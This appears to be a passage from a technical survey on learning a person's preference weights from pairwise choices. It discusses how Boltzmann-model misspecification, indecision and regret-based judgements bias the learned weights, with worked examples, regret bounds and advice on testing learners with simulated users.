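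| Answers | Posterior spread | Weight error | Weight error, Boltzmann passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.44 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| 600 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 0.21 |
| 2,400 | 0.11 | 1.78 | 0.10 |

After 2,400 answers, the learner's weight error is 16 times its posterior spread, so the spread doesn't reveal the error. Held-out accuracy doesn't reveal it either. The best fit picks her more frequent answer to every kind of question, so it predicts 87% of her answers, the most any learner could, while her true weights would predict only 54%. Comparing predicted and actual frequencies for each kind of question does reveal the error, because she picks the faster ride 88% of the time where the learner predicts 70%.

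Another check that works without w* is to fit the model to two different sets of questions from the same person. If the estimates differ by much more than their posterior spreads, something in the model is wrong. Under the right model, the mix of questions affects how fast the estimate converges but not where it ends up. Here the model is wrong, and the mix also changes where the estimate ends up. If only a tenth of the questions are trade-offs, the best fit moves to (1.29, 1.57), and without any trade-offs it is exactly (2, 1). Two learners that choose different questions can therefore converge on different weights for the same person.

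### Indifference and conflict

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer an account of why people might answer like this passenger. They suppose that a person has several priorities and doesn't always merge them into one score. In their simplest version, each priority concerns one feature, and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The person adds up the weighted evidence for option A, s⁺, and separately the evidence for option B, s⁻. Two thresholds, τᵣ and τₖ, then determine her state of mind:

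- She is indifferent if s⁺ + s⁻ is below τᵣ, because little is at stake.
- She is conflicted if a lot is at stake but |s⁺ − s⁻| is less than τₖ(s⁺ + s⁻).
- Otherwise she has a clear preference.

Suppose her weights are 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on gap, A is better by 0.5 on speed, and B is better by 0.6 on gap. Then s⁺ is 0.30 and s⁻ is 0.24. If both thresholds are 0.25, she is conflicted, because the difference, 0.06, is less than a quarter of the sum, 0.54. A Boltzmann model with β = 10 uses only the difference and predicts that she picks A 65% of the time. If both thresholds are zero, the two accounts are the same.

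Flanigan and Si found evidence of such states when they coded 20 interviews in which people decided who should receive a kidney. Eighteen people showed some sign of indecision in at least one of three choices. Long hedging counted as a sign, so some of the 18 may still have been able to decide.

### A stopping rule that wrong weights can pass

Flanigan and Si then tested what happens when conflicted or indifferent people have to pick an option anyway. Each simulated decision was a choice among five candidates, each with five features between 0 and 1. They drew 40 sets of true weights. The learner chose its questions by mutual information and assumed the Boltzmann model throughout. The simulated users followed that model when they had a clear preference. When they didn't, one type of user still followed it, a second flipped a coin, a third went by the most important feature on which the options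 differed, and the fourth picked the candidate most like themselves.

The learner stopped once its posterior mean had changed by less than 0.01 for five answers in a row. With the passenger who plays safe, it would eventually stop with a weight error of 1.78.

A rule that stops learning once the steps are small can also stop too early when the model of the person is right, because the steps shrink faster than the error. If a learner averages n measurements with a standard deviation of 1, the latest one moves the average by about 1/n, but the average is still off by about 1/√n. The steps fall below 0.01 after about 100 measurements, when the typical error is still 0.1.

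In the simulation, the rule worked for users who always followed the Boltzmann model, and the final error in their learned weights was negligible. But in a second experiment, the error for the same kind of user was still 0.16 after 100 questions, so the runs that converged were probably longer than a real person would tolerate.

### Weight error and two kinds of regret

Flanigan and Si measured weight error by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true weights, which can't exceed 2. For the three types of user who departed from the model, the final error was between 0.28 and 0.48, or 14% to 24% of that maximum.

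Average regret was the reward lost over 300 random decisions, as a share of the total difference between the best and worst candidates. Worst-case regret was the largest loss on any possible decision, as a share of the largest possible difference.

| What undecided users did | Average regret | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
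| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Average regret stayed small because most decisions don't depend on the exact weights. If a system chooses between two options and their feature difference is equally likely to point in any direction, the expected loss is (1 − m)/2 of the expected gap in reward between them, where m is the cosine. At a cosine of 0.95, the loss is 2.5% of that gap. The simulated decisions had five candidates, so the formula is only a rough guide to them, but average regret followed the cosine closely.

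Worst-case regret depends on the single decision where the error in the weights loses the most value. Suppose the true weights are (0.8, 0.2) and the estimate is (0.6, 0.4). If one candidate is 0.67 better than another on the first feature and 1 worse on the second, the learner rates the two about equal. The first candidate is actually worth 0.33 more, and a slight change in the features is enough to make the learner reject it.

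Coin-flipping users had lower average regret than users who followed their most important feature, but higher worst-case regret. Following one feature led the learner to overrate it by 0.13 on average, so its mistakes favoured something the user cared about, whereas coin flips caused errors in all directions.

Flanigan and Si also prove that an L1 weight error of ε limits regret to 2ε. Every feature is between 0 and 1, so using the estimated weights instead of the true ones changes any decision rule's score by at most ε. The best rule's score can be ε too low, and the score of the rule the learner chooses can be ε too high. The argument behind the Euclidean limit on regret removes the factor of two, because two rules can't differ by more than 1 on any feature. This gives a limit of ε, or 0.28 to 0.48 in the simulation, not far above the worst-case losses of 0.17 to 0.39. When the model of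 how the person answers is wrong, ε stops shrinking, so the limit on regret does too.

Letting people report that they couldn't decide greatly reduced the error when the learner modelled those reports. With both thresholds at 0.4, its L1 error after 100 questions was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers from an ideal Boltzmann user. A learner that discarded the undecided questions did worst, at 0.34, because the remaining answers were a biased sample. These results assume that people report their indecision accurately, but real people may overuse the option to save effort.

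### Judging a clip by its regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question the assumption that people compare the summed rewards of two segments, which are short clips of behaviour. They propose that people compare how far each segment falls short of the best possible decisions. If actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, this shortfall is

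regret of a segment = V*(start) − (summed reward + V*(end))

where V*(s) is the best total reward obtainable from state s. The person then follows a Boltzmann model in which lower regret takes the place of higher reward.

Suppose a van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a destination four steps away. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps further away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The clips' regrets are −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

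The two models also differ in what their answers can reveal. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers under the regret model identify the set of best policies. Answers under the summed-reward model can fail to do so in three situations:

- **The person makes no errors.** Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. It is better than a certain 0, but would be worse if the prize were 9. Somebody who compares outcomes without error ranks winning above 0 and 0 above losing in both cases, so her answers can't show whether the gamble is worth taking.
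- **Runs can end at different times.** Adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. But the van would then gain 1 per step and avoid its destination.
- **Each clip is one step long.** The answers give no information about the discount factor, which can change the best policy.

These results assume the learner's model of the person is right. If the person judges by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the learner's model leaves out the terms V*(end) − V*(start), which are potential shaping with V* as the potential. A flexible reward function can absorb these terms, fit every answer and still lead to the best policy, as long as it doesn't also add a constant to each step. A weighted sum of a few features usually can't represent the shaping, so its weights will be wrong.

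Knox and colleagues compared the models on real people by teaching 50 participants a delivery game whose rewards were stated in dollars, so that the true reward was known. The participants then gave 1,812 preferences between clips. On held-out answers, the log-loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model described these people better, though its predictions were still far from certain.

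Both models led to near-optimal policies when they learned from about 180 preferences or more. With about 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The researchers collected some of the clips solely to help the summed-reward model. Without those clips, it produced policies worse than random driving.

### Watching somebody who is still learning

A person may also still be learning what she likes while the system observes her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not the rewards she receives.

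The first assumption is only that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss per choice shrinks to zero. Suppose she always takes the ring road. This is optimal if the ring road is worth 1 and the village road 0, but also if both are worth 0.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so any prediction of her rewards will be at least 0.35 away from one of the two reward functions, however long the observer watches. The observer can still learn her preferred action by assuming it is whatever she did last. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss from copying her exceeds her own by at most 1.

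A person who makes Boltzmann errors reveals more. Suppose her reward estimates have settled, β is 1, and she takes the ring road 60% of the time, the village road 30% and the motorway 10%. The ring road must then be worth ln(60/30) = 0.69 more to her than the village road, and the village road ln(30/10) = 1.10 more than the motorway. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's reward error when the observer knows β and the person's estimates are still converging. If her average error falls as 1/√T over T choices, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The limit is looser if she rarely takes some options. They conjecture but don't prove a similar limit on the loss from acting on the predicted rewards.

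Mistakes are therefore useful to the observer, because they show how much worse the other options are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that knowing only the best action may not be enough in a new environment. If roadworks close the ring road, the observer of the no-regret learner has no basis for choosing between the other two routes.

### Simulated users who break the model

Many simulated users follow the learner's own model of how people answer, so the best fit is w*, the true weights. A test with such a user can measure how fast the learner converges, but it can't detect convergence on the wrong weights.

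Knox and colleagues also ran a comparison of this kind on 100 random delivery maps. The regret model learned better from regret-based answers than the summed-reward model did from answers based on summed reward. This suggests that regret-based answers are more informative, but only the human data could show that people give such answers.

A better test gives every learner the same set of users, including some who break its assumptions. Flanigan and Si kept the true weights and random seeds the same while they changed how the user answered, so any difference in the results came from the answers. Useful variations include users who:

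- have a different β from the one the learner assumes, or one that changes between questions
- fall back on a rule of thumb when a choice is hard
- judge clips by regret
- learn or grow tired during the session
- care about a feature that the learner doesn't have

Varying how far the person departs from the learner's model also helps. If the passenger who plays safe follows her rule on only a quarter of trade-offs, the weight error levels off at 0.45 and the learner still gets the order of her two weights right. If she follows it on half of them, the error levels off at 0.84 and the learner gets the order wrong. An experimenter who tested only one of these rates could misjudge how robust the learner is.

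### When a wrong model is good enough

One reply is that wrong weights don't matter if the system behaves well. Flanigan and Si's simulation partly supports this, because average regret was low, and so does the delivery game, where the summed-reward model produced near-optimal policies.

This holds elsewhere only if the system's decisions resemble the ones in the test. The passenger who plays safe loses nothing when one ride is both faster and further from other cars, but she loses 1 whenever she faces an even trade between speed and gap, because the car then makes the same cautious choice she did. A route planner will usually discard any route that is worse on both features before it compares the rest, so nearly all its close decisions are trade-offs. Average regret over random options can therefore understate how much she would lose.

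The person's preferences must also apply to each decision separately. Suppose an allocation system handles two equally common kinds of case, can favour group A or group B in each, and a person wants 51% of its decisions to favour A. The best rule is to favour A in one kind of case and B in the other. A question about one kind of case doesn't specify what the system does in the other, and if she averages over both possibilities, she will slightly prefer A each time. A learner that treats the cases separately can fit her answers perfectly, and will favour A in both. Flanigan and Si calculate the loss for an example of this kind. With the numbers here, it is 0.48, while the worst possible rule loses 0.52. More questions about single cases wouldn't expose the mistake, so the learner would have to ask her to compare whole rules.
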